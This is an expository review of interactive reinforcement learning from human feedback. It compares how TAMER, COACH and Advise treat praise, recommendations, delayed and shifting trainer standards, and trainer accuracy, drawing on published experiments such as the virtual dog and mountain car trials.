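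A smaller comparison showed that the assumed delay affects performance. Trainers often waited for the pins to fall, two to four seconds after the throw, before they responded. Deep TAMER assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds, which gives slightly over half of the credit to events at least two seconds old. Knox and Stone had suggested a curve that peaks early and falls quickly, which gives such events only about 1 per cent of the credit. Eight people trained agents with that curve, and their agents did worse.

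Once the model is good enough, it can also give feedback in the trainer's place. In GUIDE, a system from 2024, a learned model of the trainer can continue giving feedback after the person stops. The Tetris agents stopped learning when their trainers stopped giving feedback, but an agent with such a model can keep learning without more work from the trainer. The risk is that the model reflects the trainer's standards from when she stopped, and a better agent may need stricter ones.

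### Evidence that trainers change their standards

Knox and Stone suspected from the start that a trainer's standards were a "moving target" and that people would expect more from an agent as it improved. They recommended learning methods that could follow gradual changes, but didn't test the idea. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

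People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous reward).

Each dog made three trips, and its behaviour was fixed in advance. On the first two trips, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe but roundabout route, and others took the best route. On the last trip, every dog took the roundabout route, so all the trainers judged the same first step but had seen different behaviour before it.

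Trainers gave that step an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had taken the same route before, and −10.8 if it had previously been good. The scores in the first group differed significantly from those in each of the others. This is much better evidence than the common observation that people give less feedback over time, which might only mean that they are tired. Players in Sophie's Kitchen gave more feedback for most of their training.

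The result clearly shows that people judge an action partly by what the agent usually does, but the formula they use is less clear. They gave the unchanged dog the lowest scores, though not significantly lower than those of the dog that got worse. If they had judged only improvement, the unchanged dog should have scored about zero and the dog that got worse should have scored below zero. Perhaps people were annoyed that the unchanged dog had ignored two rounds of correction, as it was programmed to do.

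### COACH treats feedback as a comparison

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from state s.

An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues illustrates this with three actions. Suppose their Q values are 2, 4 and 5, and the agent behaves perfectly in every other state, so these values stay fixed. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 2, and the middle action merits feedback of about 4 − 2 = +2. Once the agent has settled on the middle action, V is 4 and that action merits 0. When the agent has learned the best action, V is 5 and the middle action merits −1.

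Animal trainers deliberately work this way. They praise a clumsy first attempt, stop praising it once the animal does it reliably, and later reject the clumsy version in favour of a better one. This also saves effort, because a trainer can stop praising what the agent already does.

Actor-critic methods normally calculate an estimate of the advantage with their critic. In COACH, the trainer's feedback f takes its place, and the agent changes the parameters of its policy, θ, directly:

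Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and its gradient, ∇π(s, a), gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by the probability prevents common actions from gaining more simply because the agent takes them more often. If the agent chooses among three equally likely actions with the softmax rule and α is 0.05, feedback of +2 raises the chosen action's probability from 33.3% to about 35.6%, feedback of −1 lowers it to about 32.2%, and no feedback leaves it unchanged.

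MacGlashan and colleagues argue that if the feedback equals the advantage, the agent will converge on a policy that no small change could improve. The trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it from the agent's behaviour.

COACH handles delayed feedback by applying it to an action a fixed number of steps back and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before it. On a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, the researchers set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary praise and criticism, the strength halved for roughly every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special reward of +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reinforce a long sequence of behaviour with one button.

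### How the two methods compare

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Q-learning, TAMER and COACH with simulated trainers on an 8 × 5 grid. The agent had to reach a goal without entering certain cells. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER, simplified | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal or entering a forbidden cell | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable when feedback also reached earlier steps |
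| For each correct action | Poor, because of positive circuits | Best | Nearly as good |
| For improvement on the current policy | 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved in 100 episodes | Best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, and COACH performed best with the other kinds. However, the 29% failure rate is weaker evidence against TAMER than it looks, because the simplified version added up feedback, while the real algorithm fits its predictions to it and would have adjusted to changing standards more quickly. Suppose that an action earns +2 five times and then −1 each time after that, with a learning rate of 0.2. Adding up the feedback gives a total of 2 after the praise, and it takes eleven criticisms to push the total below zero. A fitted prediction reaches about 1.34 after the praise and falls below zero after four criticisms.

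Fitting causes a different problem, which the researchers demonstrated on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

The reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the model lowered its predicted approval for staying still. Suppose the predictions are 1.5 for staying and 1.3 for moving. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 for staying reduces the 1.5 to 1.25, and moving becomes the better choice. COACH doesn't have this problem because it makes an action more likely after any positive feedback.

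The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. One was to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. For another, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not these two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. However, the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who used the strategies that suit COACH, such as giving less praise as the robot improved. The study shows that COACH can work on a robot, but it provides little evidence of how an ordinary user would fare with either method.

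*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the original algorithm can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage. They proposed a variant, episodic COACH, and proved that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds.

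### When stored praise goes out of date

If trainers judge actions relative to the current policy, a stored judgement is only reliable while the agent behaves as it did when the judgement was made. In the earlier example, the action with a Q value of 4 deserved +2 when V was 2, but it deserves −1 once V rises to 5. An agent that stored the +2 now has the wrong sign, and checking the trainer's accuracy at the time would not have caught the error because the +2 was correct then.

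A wrong sign isn't always harmful to TAMER, because the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. Under one policy, every advantage in a state is Q minus the same V, so advantages rank the actions in the same order as Q values do. The ranking can be wrong when TAMER combines judgements made before and after the policy changes. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 4 and 5, and the agent usually takes the worst. The trainer gives +2 when it tries the middle action. The agent switches to that action, which raises V to 4, so the trainer gives only +1 when it tries the best one. Both judgements are correct, but a model that fits them predicts more approval for the middle action than for the best one, so the agent goes back to the middle action.

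How often this happens depends on how trainers respond next. A trainer who followed the advantage formula would give the middle action 0 from then on, which TAMER treats as silence, so the agent would keep choosing it. But when the virtual dog repeated a mediocre route, the people training it gave it −18.3 on average. Criticism like that would lower the prediction for the middle action until the best action had the highest prediction. Real trainers may therefore get TAMER unstuck by departing from the formula, though this would take more interactions.

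Deep TAMER is in principle more vulnerable to changes in a trainer's standards because it never deletes old feedback. If its buffer holds three judgements of +2 for an action, seven judgements of −1 are needed to bring the average below zero. Yet all nine Bowling agents matched or beat their trainers within 15 minutes. Those trainers often waited to see how many pins fell, and seeing this result may have kept their standards steadier. Longer training, or a task with no obvious score, would be a harder test.

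Giving old judgements less weight would help, but the trainer would then have to repeat the ones that are still correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing agents that work with any kind of feedback or that infer which kind a trainer is giving. They also note that instructions can change how people give feedback, so an experimenter could ask trainers to judge each action against the best one available. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists shifting feedback among the changes that established guarantees for fixed reward shaping don't cover. According to that survey, it is still unresolved how quickly a learning signal can adapt without making the agent unstable.

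Informative advice largely avoids the problem. "Push right" recommends an action in a state, and if that action is best for an agent that plays well from then on, it stays the best however much the agent improves. This is a reason to prefer recommendations for long-term storage, regardless of how many bits they carry. A stored recommendation can still be wrong, or the agent may use it in states where it doesn't apply.

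## Right and wrong labels as evidence about the best action, the Advise method

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, a method in which the trainer may say "right" or "wrong" after the agent acts. The agent treats this label as possibly mistaken evidence about whether the action was the best choice in that state, and never turns it into a reward. TAMER and COACH, by contrast, both treat a trainer's response as a quantity.

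### From labels to probabilities

For every action in every state, the agent keeps a count, D, of "right" labels minus "wrong" labels. The designer sets one other number, C, which is the assumed accuracy of the trainer. The probability that an action is good is then:

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Advise applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds that an action is good. A trainer who is correct 80% of the time calls a good action "right" with probability 0.8 and a bad one "right" with probability 0.2. Each "right" therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. After three "right" labels, the odds are 64 to 1 and the probability is about 0.985. If the trainer then gives two "wrong" labels, the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.8. If the trainer is correct only half the time, the labels give no information and the probability stays at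 0.5.

The agent also learns from its own experience. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each Q entry instead of a single number. The agent samples from those ranges to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It then multiplies each action's probability by the one from the labels and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

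### One good action or several

The formula above judges each action separately, so it allows a state to have several good actions. In their own experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a different formula, which assumes that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind. It gives action a this weight:

C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions)

Under this assumption, "right" for one action also counts as evidence against the others. The two formulas can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose an agent can move in four directions, its own experience gives "up" a 20% chance, and the trainer has labelled only "up". With C at 0.8, the labels change that chance as follows.

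| D for "up" | Probability that "up" is good, judged separately | Chance of moving up if several actions may be good | Chance of moving up if only one is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | 33% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 29% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 9% | 6% |
| −3 | 0.015 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

When several actions may be good, praise can at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled one, because the probability that the action is good can only rise from 0.5 to 1. Criticism can reduce the weight almost to zero. This version therefore learns much more from "wrong" than from "right", which is a drawback when people mostly praise, as the players in Sophie's Kitchen did.

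The one-best version learns more from praise but assumes that each state has only one best action, which is often false. If two actions are equally good and each has a D of 3, the labels favour them equally. If one has a D of 5 because the trainer happened to label it more often, its weight becomes 16 times that of the other. This does little harm, since both actions are good. In their published reply to the NIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping*, the researchers say that praise for several good actions still makes them more likely than bad ones, only more slowly. Their experiments didn't test this, because where a state had more than one best action, they subtracted 10 from the reward for the extra ones so that only one remained.

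### Tests with simulated trainers

The tests used two small video games. In Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid, the agent had to eat two food pellets while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid, it had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a simulated trainer used these answers to label the agent's actions right or wrong, with a set frequency and accuracy.

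Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other ways of using the same labels. Reward shaping added a bonus or penalty to the reward. Action biasing instead added a bonus or penalty to an action's Q value, only when the agent was choosing what to do. With control sharing, the agent sometimes took the action with the best feedback and otherwise followed its own policy. In all three, a weight set how much the labels influenced the agent. The weight rose with each new label and decayed between labels.

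The table gives the gain in total reward over 300 episodes. An agent learning alone scores 0, and 1 appears to be the highest possible total. The published table swaps the accuracy and availability of the two middle cases, so the descriptions here follow its headings and the paper's text.

| Simulated trainer | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
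| Labels every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
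| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases and never did noticeably worse than the agent learning alone. With a tenth as many labels, it still kept about a quarter of its gain in Pac-Man and a third in Frogger. One reviewer wanted to see results with labels on fewer than 1% of actions, which would be closer to what a busy person might provide, but the published experiments don't go below 10%.

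The comparison somewhat favored Advise, because the researchers gave it the trainer's true accuracy in each case. They tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer and kept those settings when the trainer was less accurate. Action biasing might have done better with retuning. In Pac-Man, a large bonus helped when labels were 80% correct but badly hurt performance when they were 55% correct. At that lower accuracy, using no bonus worked best. Still, having to retune a method for every trainer is a drawback.

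The other three methods also need retuning when the task grows. On a 6 × 6 Frogger grid with four cars, where the simulated trainer labelled actions in 33,360 different states, Advise still beat the unaided agent, but the others made almost no difference with their old settings. In the small version of Frogger, any reward shaping bonus above 1 could also send the agent into endless loops, the positive circuits that Najar and Chetouani warn about.

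### What the comparison was about

In the original paper, the trainer labels an action that the agent has just taken, so Advise uses evaluative advice. In 2022, Bignold and colleagues incorrectly cited the paper as a comparison with TAMER in which informative advice usually helped the agent more. TAMER was not among the methods compared, but action biasing and control sharing were, and both come from Knox and Stone, who created TAMER. This may explain the confusion.

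Zhang and colleagues, like Najar and Chetouani, class Advise as evaluative feedback. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl describe it as learning from human critique. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes it the same way and used it as the critique method in a comparison with action advice.

The mistake is easy to make because Griffith and colleagues call the labels "policy advice", and if each state has only one best action, a stored "right" works much like a stored recommendation. But the agent has to try an action before the trainer can label it. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) treats this as a practical weakness, because the trainer can prevent a harmful action only by speaking before the agent takes it.

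The experiment therefore provides no evidence that informative advice works better than evaluative advice. Every method received the same labels, each carrying at most 1 bit, and the methods differed in how the agent used them. Bignold and colleagues suspected that larger messages had biased the result, but no method received larger messages.

Action biasing and control sharing both change the agent's choice directly, so both count as policy shaping in the sense used here. Action biasing scored higher than reward shaping in all eight cases, often by very little, but control sharing scored lower in all eight, so policy shaping did not always beat reward shaping. Advise also changes the choice directly, but it weighs the labels by how reliable they are, and this seems to have accounted for much of its advantage when labels were often wrong.

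### Labels from 26 people

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with labels from 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). The volunteers played Pac-Man, practised labelling, and then watched a five-minute video of the game on each of two boards. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and they could press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games on each board using their labels. The researchers set C to 0.7 and used the formula that allows several good actions.

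They later showed the volunteers mirror images of the same videos with new instructions. They told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The table shows the average score over the 1,000 games.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
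| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

With open instructions, people improved the score two to three times as much as the simulated trainer did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The simulated trainer used one strategy that always won and labeled any departure from it wrong, even when the alternative would also have won. People accepted different ways of winning. When a task has several solutions, agreement with one of them is therefore a poor measure of a trainer's accuracy, and tests with simulated trainers built this way may underestimate what people can contribute.

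Labeling also took only five minutes of watching for each board, and the agent used those labels throughout the 1,000 games without requesting more. However, the volunteers judged recorded games, so the agent wasn't changing in response to them as they watched. The experiment therefore can't show whether their standards would have shifted in live training, as the trainers' standards did in the virtual dog experiment.

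### How to interpret silence

On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the actions. Telling them that silence meant "good" made their labels less useful, while telling them that it meant "bad" made little difference. The wording of the instructions may explain this. People in the "good" group were asked to press the "correct" key only when they were sure an action was the best one, and the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man could have done better. That probably removed some useful praise and added criticism of reasonable moves. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because both groups gave these labels at the end of the session.

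Cederborg and colleagues also changed how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" improved learning on both boards, even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". This may have helped mainly because it taught the agent to copy competent play, rather than because people are silent when they approve. The researchers had played the recorded games themselves, and their moves were much better than random. Labelling every move in the videos "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". In live training, an agent's early moves are often poor, and counting silence as "good" could reinforce them.

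### Counts that later labels can correct

Like TAMER, Advise keeps advice after using it, so both are exceptions to the claim by Bignold and colleagues (2021) that interactive methods discard it. A "right" label stays in the count and affects the agent's choice every time the agent returns to that state. Unlike advice in the scheme that Bignold and colleagues propose, the count doesn't fade with time, but a trainer can reverse it by giving the opposite label.

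Wrongly praising a bad action is easier to correct than wrongly criticising the best one. The agent takes an action more often after praise, which gives the trainer more chances to object, but less often after criticism, so chances to correct the mistake become rare. In the earlier example, the agent still has a 6% or 9% chance of moving up on each visit after one mistaken "wrong". After three, the chance is less than 1%, so the trainer might wait more than a hundred visits for an opportunity to say "right". An 80% accurate trainer would rarely make three such mistakes in a row, but someone who misunderstands the task might make them every time.

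The NIPS reviewer who asked for tests with fewer labels also asked about trainers who raise their standards on purpose, as animal trainers do. Griffith and colleagues replied that early praise would guide exploration and that the agent's own learning would take over once the praise stopped. But the praise stays in the count after the trainer stops giving it, so canceling five early "right" labels takes five "wrong" ones, unless the agent's own experience outweighs them.

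The counts also apply only to the exact state in which the trainer gave the label, which is a serious limit in a game with 33,360 states. Harrison and colleagues replaced the counts with a model that links descriptions in ordinary language to states and actions, so that the agent could use it on Frogger maps it had never seen. They trained the model beforehand, so later labels couldn't correct it, and they had the agent rely on it less as learning went on.

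### When the assumed accuracy is wrong

Advise needs a value for C before training starts, but nobody knows how accurate a new trainer will be. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C with labels that were 80% correct. Setting C to 0.55 wasted most of the advice, and the agent learned little faster than it would have without advice. Setting it to 1 helped in these two games, and they recommend erring slightly on the high side. That seems risky with a real person. If C is 1 and an action has received just one more "wrong" label than "right" labels, its probability is zero, so the agent never takes it again and the trainer can't correct the mistake.

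Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C during training instead. Suppose a trainer has given an action three "right" labels and one "wrong", and the agent's experience and the labels together make it 90% likely that the action is best. The expected number of correct labels is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 out of 4, so the new estimate of C is 0.7. This changes the weight given to the labels, and therefore the probability that the action is best, so the agent repeats the calculation until C settles. It then averages the estimates across the states it visits, giving more weight to states with more labels and larger learned values.

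They tested this in Pac-Man with simulated trainers who labelled a fifth of the agent's actions. Fixing C at 0.8 severely damaged learning when a trainer's real accuracy was very different. When the agent estimated C instead, a trainer who was right only 20% of the time became about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to treat each label as evidence for the opposite label.

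However, the agent judges its trainer partly by its own experience, and it has very little at the start, when advice would help most. The estimate also measures how well the trainer agrees with the reward function, so if the designer has written a poor one, a sensible trainer will look unreliable, and the agent may even learn to do the opposite of what she says. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that the people running the system check both the trainer and the reward when the estimate is low. The method also assumes that a trainer is equally accurate everywhere, which wouldn't hold for someone who understands most of a task but is consistently wrong about one part.

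### Combining several trainers

Once the agent has an accuracy estimate for each trainer, it can combine their labels by multiplying the probabilities. A "right" from a trainer with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds for an action by 9, while one from a trainer with 60% accuracy multiplies them by only 1.5. One label from the first trainer therefore outweighs five from the second. Yamagata and colleagues combined labels from eight simulated trainers, with accuracies spread evenly from 20% to 90%. The agent learned faster than it did without trainers or with C fixed at 0.8 for all of them, and all eight estimates converged on the true values.

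*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) proposes a method for the early period, when the estimates are still unreliable. The agent starts with a vote weighted by its trust in each trainer and moves towards the Bayesian calculation as it becomes less uncertain about the trainers.

Some weighting of this kind seems necessary when advice is poor. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained an agent that obeyed a simulated trainer whenever it recommended an action. The agent failed badly when the advice's accuracy or availability was below 60%. Advise, however, roughly matched an unaided agent when only 55% of its labels were correct. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the goal in Mesto and Cruz's task moved every ten episodes and a mistaken trainer always recommended the worst action. Still, an agent with an estimate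 of its advice's accuracy can ignore advice that is nearly worthless.

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that trainers make their mistakes independently. If four trainers with 80% accuracy all say "right", the odds rise to 256 to 1. But if all four learned the task from the same faulty manual, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one trainer's label, and the odds should be nearer 4 to 1. Estimating each trainer's accuracy separately doesn't correct for these shared mistakes.

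Mesto and Cruz (2026), in *The Consensus Paradox*, found a related failure in a grid world where the goal changed during training. Four expert trainers guided the agent, and the methods of combining their advice that produced the most agreement had the lowest success rate, at 32.3%. Choosing a trainer at random achieved 34.5%. According to Mesto and Cruz, weighting votes by confidence amplified outdated expertise. The gap is only 2.2 percentage points, and disagreement correlated only weakly with success (0.277), so disagreement is not a dependable sign of good advice. Agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy either, especially after the task has changed.

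## A trial of evaluative against informative advice with twenty people

Most tests of Advise used simulated trainers, whose accuracy the researchers set in advance. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice*, Bignold and colleagues measured the accuracy of real people. Ten people judged the actions of a mountain car agent, and ten others recommended actions to it. The recommendations were right 94.87% of the time and the judgements 48.47%.

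The second figure is remarkably low. Two of the agent's three actions are wrong in almost every state, so a person who always pressed "bad" would have been right about 67% of the time against an agent acting at random. The participants did worse, even though they had just heard the solution to the task.

### How the trial worked

The participants were students with no experience of machine learning. Both groups heard the same explanation of how the car moves and what the best behaviour would be, but received different instructions on how to give advice. One group could rate the agent's last action as good or bad, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other group could recommend a push to the left or the right.

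Each person helped one agent through one learning episode. They had 500 milliseconds to give advice at each step, a window adjustable by 25%. They didn't have to advise at every step and could stop at any time. The agent acted at random with probability 0.05 and otherwise chose the action with the highest value. It could also do nothing, but people could not recommend that.

Bignold and colleagues then scored each piece of advice against the best action for that state. They also asked the participants how well they understood the task, how accurate they thought they had been, how well the agent had followed their advice, and whether they had spent the right amount of time on it.

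### What the participants did

The table combines the trial's results with the exact percentages given in Bignold and colleagues' 2021 study, which uses them to set up simulated trainers. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the kind of advice had no effect.

| Measure | Evaluative advice | Informative advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.47% | 94.87% | 0.00000000002 |
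| Number of steps with advice | Fewer than half as many | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | 26.86% | 47.32% | 0.110 |
| Understanding of the task before training, self-rated | Higher | Lower | 0.054 |
| Understanding of the task after training, self-rated | Similar | Similar | 0.698 |
| How well the agent followed advice, rated by the participant | Lower | Higher | 0.115 |

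People who recommended actions therefore gave more and better advice, although the difference in the rate of advice between the groups is uncertain. Most people in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent, which suggests that the extra advice was not much of a burden. But the question was only about time, and someone can find a session tedious or frustrating without minding its length.

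Before training, the people who were going to judge actions rated their understanding higher than those who were going to give informative advice. Bignold and colleagues suggest that evaluative advice may be easier to understand, but the evaluative advice in this trial was much worse than the informative advice.

Participants who recommended actions were also more confident in their own accuracy, and thought the agent followed their advice better, than those who judged its actions. This is unsurprising because an agent can obey a recommendation at once, while a judgement changes a number that the trainer can't see. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites earlier work in which people's satisfaction with teaching was closely related to how quickly the agent responded and whether it did as they advised. The judges may also have been right that the agent followed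 their advice less well, since an agent can't learn much from labels that are wrong half the time.

### Why a late judgement can be wrong

Bignold and colleagues suggest that the difference in accuracy is largely due to latency, the time a person takes to decide on advice and enter it. If the person is too slow, the program applies the advice to the next step.

Suppose the car is rolling to the right, so the best action is to push right. The agent pushes left, and the trainer decides to press "bad". An untrained agent often changes its action from one step to the next, and by the time she presses the key, it is pushing right. The program therefore records a correct push as bad. If she had been recommending actions, she would have pressed "right", and that advice would still have been correct one step later, because the best action usually stays the same between steps.

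The pattern of mistakes in the recommendations supports this explanation. Recommendations were least accurate around the states where the best action switches direction, which is where late advice would be wrong. The error rate, about one recommendation in 20, is also plausible. A person who was always one step late would make one mistake each time the car changed direction, and would have this error rate if the car rolled for about 20 steps between turns.

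The judgements showed no clear pattern across the states. Late judgements would produce this result, because the agent's next action can differ from its last one anywhere on the hill. But guessing would also produce it, so it is weak evidence that the judgements were late.

### Whether latency can explain the whole difference

A simple calculation, which is not part of the published analysis, shows how much damage latency could do. Assume that the trainer judges perfectly but always one step late, and is equally likely to comment on any action. Assume also that the agent chooses each of its three actions with equal probability at every step, and that the same single action is best on both the step being judged and the next one.

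A late judgement is then scored as correct if both actions are right, which happens 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time, or if both are wrong, which happens 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the time. The total is 5/9, or about 56%. So even if every judgement was late, people should have scored about seven percentage points higher than they did.

However, some of these assumptions are doubtful. A trainer who commented equally on every action would praise only a third of them, whereas 66.22% of the judgements in the trial were positive. If people were always one step late and mostly commented when they saw something good, the expected accuracy would be:

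0.6622 × 1/3 + 0.3378 × 2/3 = 0.446

The agent may also have repeated its actions less often than a random agent would. The optimistic starting values of the 2021 study would tend to make it try a new action if it was still in the same state at the next step. If it never repeated an action, late judgements would be right only a third of the time.

| Assumptions about the judgements | Expected accuracy |
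|---|---|
| Always correct and on time | 100% |
| One step late, with a random agent and comments on all actions equally | 55.6% |
| One step late, with a random agent and 66.22% praise | 44.6% |
| One step late, with comments on all actions equally and an agent that never repeats an action | 33.3% |
| Measured in the trial | 48.47% |

So latency could account for the entire shortfall only if nearly all the judgements were late. If the agent acted randomly and received the observed amount of praise, 93% would have to be late. Knox and Stone assumed delays of 200 to 600 milliseconds for TAMER. With those delays and a 500-millisecond window that opened as soon as the action appeared, only a quarter of responses would be late, and accuracy would be about 86%. Students new to the task may well have been slower, but checking this would require a record of their reaction times.

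### Other reasons for poor judgements

People may also have been judging the car's overall motion instead of the last push. One push changes the car's speed only slightly, so the motion on the screen is mostly the effect of gravity and earlier pushes. Someone who pressed "good" whenever the car was swinging nicely would be giving labels that had little to do with the last push. If the labels were completely unrelated to it and 66.22% were positive, they would be correct 44.6% of the time for an agent acting at random. Late judgements with the same share of positive labels would be correct equally often, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the accuracy score.

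Judging an action also takes more steps than recommending one. The participants could recommend an action by seeing which way the car was moving and pressing the matching key. To judge an action, they had to work out which way the agent had pushed, compare that with the direction of travel, and choose between "good" and "bad". Bignold and colleagues similarly suggest that people who recommend actions may be following a set of rules and need less time to assess each state.

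The participants may also have had a different standard from the experimenters. The experimenters counted a judgement as accurate only if it agreed with the best action, but the virtual dog experiment found that people judge an action partly by what the agent usually does. On the mountain car, doing nothing is normally better than pushing against the car's motion and worse than pushing with it. A person could reasonably approve of doing nothing because the agent might have done something worse, but the experimenters would count that judgement as wrong. Someone who judged this way would praise two-thirds of a random agent's actions, which is very close to the 66.22% in the trial. But people praise too much in other experiments, so the match may be a coincidence.

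These explanations have different remedies. If people were slow to respond, the program could pause after each action or divide the credit among recent steps, as TAMER does. If they couldn't tell what the agent had done, the screen could show the direction of each push more clearly. If they were using a different standard, the instructions could ask them to approve only of the best action.

There is already some evidence that pausing helps. In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, Pac-Man stopped briefly after each move, and labels from volunteers improved the agent's score. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the pause, because Pac-Man is a different game and its moves are easier to see than a push on the mountain car. But the study does show that people can usefully judge single actions under better conditions.

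### How much information the advice carried

The limit of 1 bit per message, which applied to both groups, leaves mistakes out of account. Including them makes a large difference. If the two correct answers are equally likely, and people make mistakes equally often with both, a message with accuracy p carries this many bits on average:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives about 0.71 bits for the recommendations (p = 0.9487) and about 0.0007 bits, or a thousandth as much, for the judgements (p = 0.4847).

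The assumptions fit the judgements less well, because a random agent is wrong more often than right and because people pressed "good" more often than "bad". Correcting for both makes little difference. If a third of the judged actions were correct, an accuracy of 48.47% with 66.22% praise means that people praised about 72% of the correct actions and 63% of the wrong ones. A judgement then still carries only about 0.006 bits.

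If an agent that uses Advise set its assumed accuracy to 0.9487, a single "right" from the trainer would multiply the odds that an action is good by about 18. At 0.4847, a "right" would multiply those odds by 0.94, lowering them very slightly, so the agent would effectively ignore its trainer.

These figures describe the advice as the program recorded it, which may convey less than the trainer intended. If a trainer judged every action correctly but pressed the key one step late, moving each label back by one step would recover all her judgments. No such correction would help if she was guessing. A low score is therefore a good reason to check how a system matches advice to actions before concluding that people can't judge them.

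### A task that favours recommendations

The mountain car is close to an ideal task for informative advice. One easy rule gives the best action whenever the car is moving, the researchers had explained the solution beforehand, and there were only two actions. An accuracy of about 95% is therefore probably near the upper end of what to expect from ordinary people recommending actions.

Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect advice is a bigger problem when the task is more complex or the trainer doesn't know it well. They add that trainers may need special preparation in those cases. Evaluative advice is more useful when people can recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it, as with the Deep TAMER agents that outscored their trainers at Bowling.

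Some forms of advice fall between evaluative and informative. In *CueLearner* (2025), a trainer gives relative feedback by picking from a few simple options to indicate how the agent should improve its action. The paper presents this as more informative than a score and less work than naming the best action. It would make little difference on the mountain car, where telling the agent to push further to the right is almost the same as telling it to push right. It could matter much more for steering or moving an arm, where a person may know the direction of an error but not its size.

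The agents' behaviour also complicates the comparison. Agents that received recommendations reached higher speeds and visited more states. In both groups, people commented more often in states at the edges of the range, which an agent reaches once it has learned something useful. Bignold and colleagues suggest that advice is easier to give in those states. Good recommendations may therefore have led the agent into states where people found it easier to give more advice. That is an advantage of informative advice on this task, but it means the two groups weren't advising on the same behaviour.

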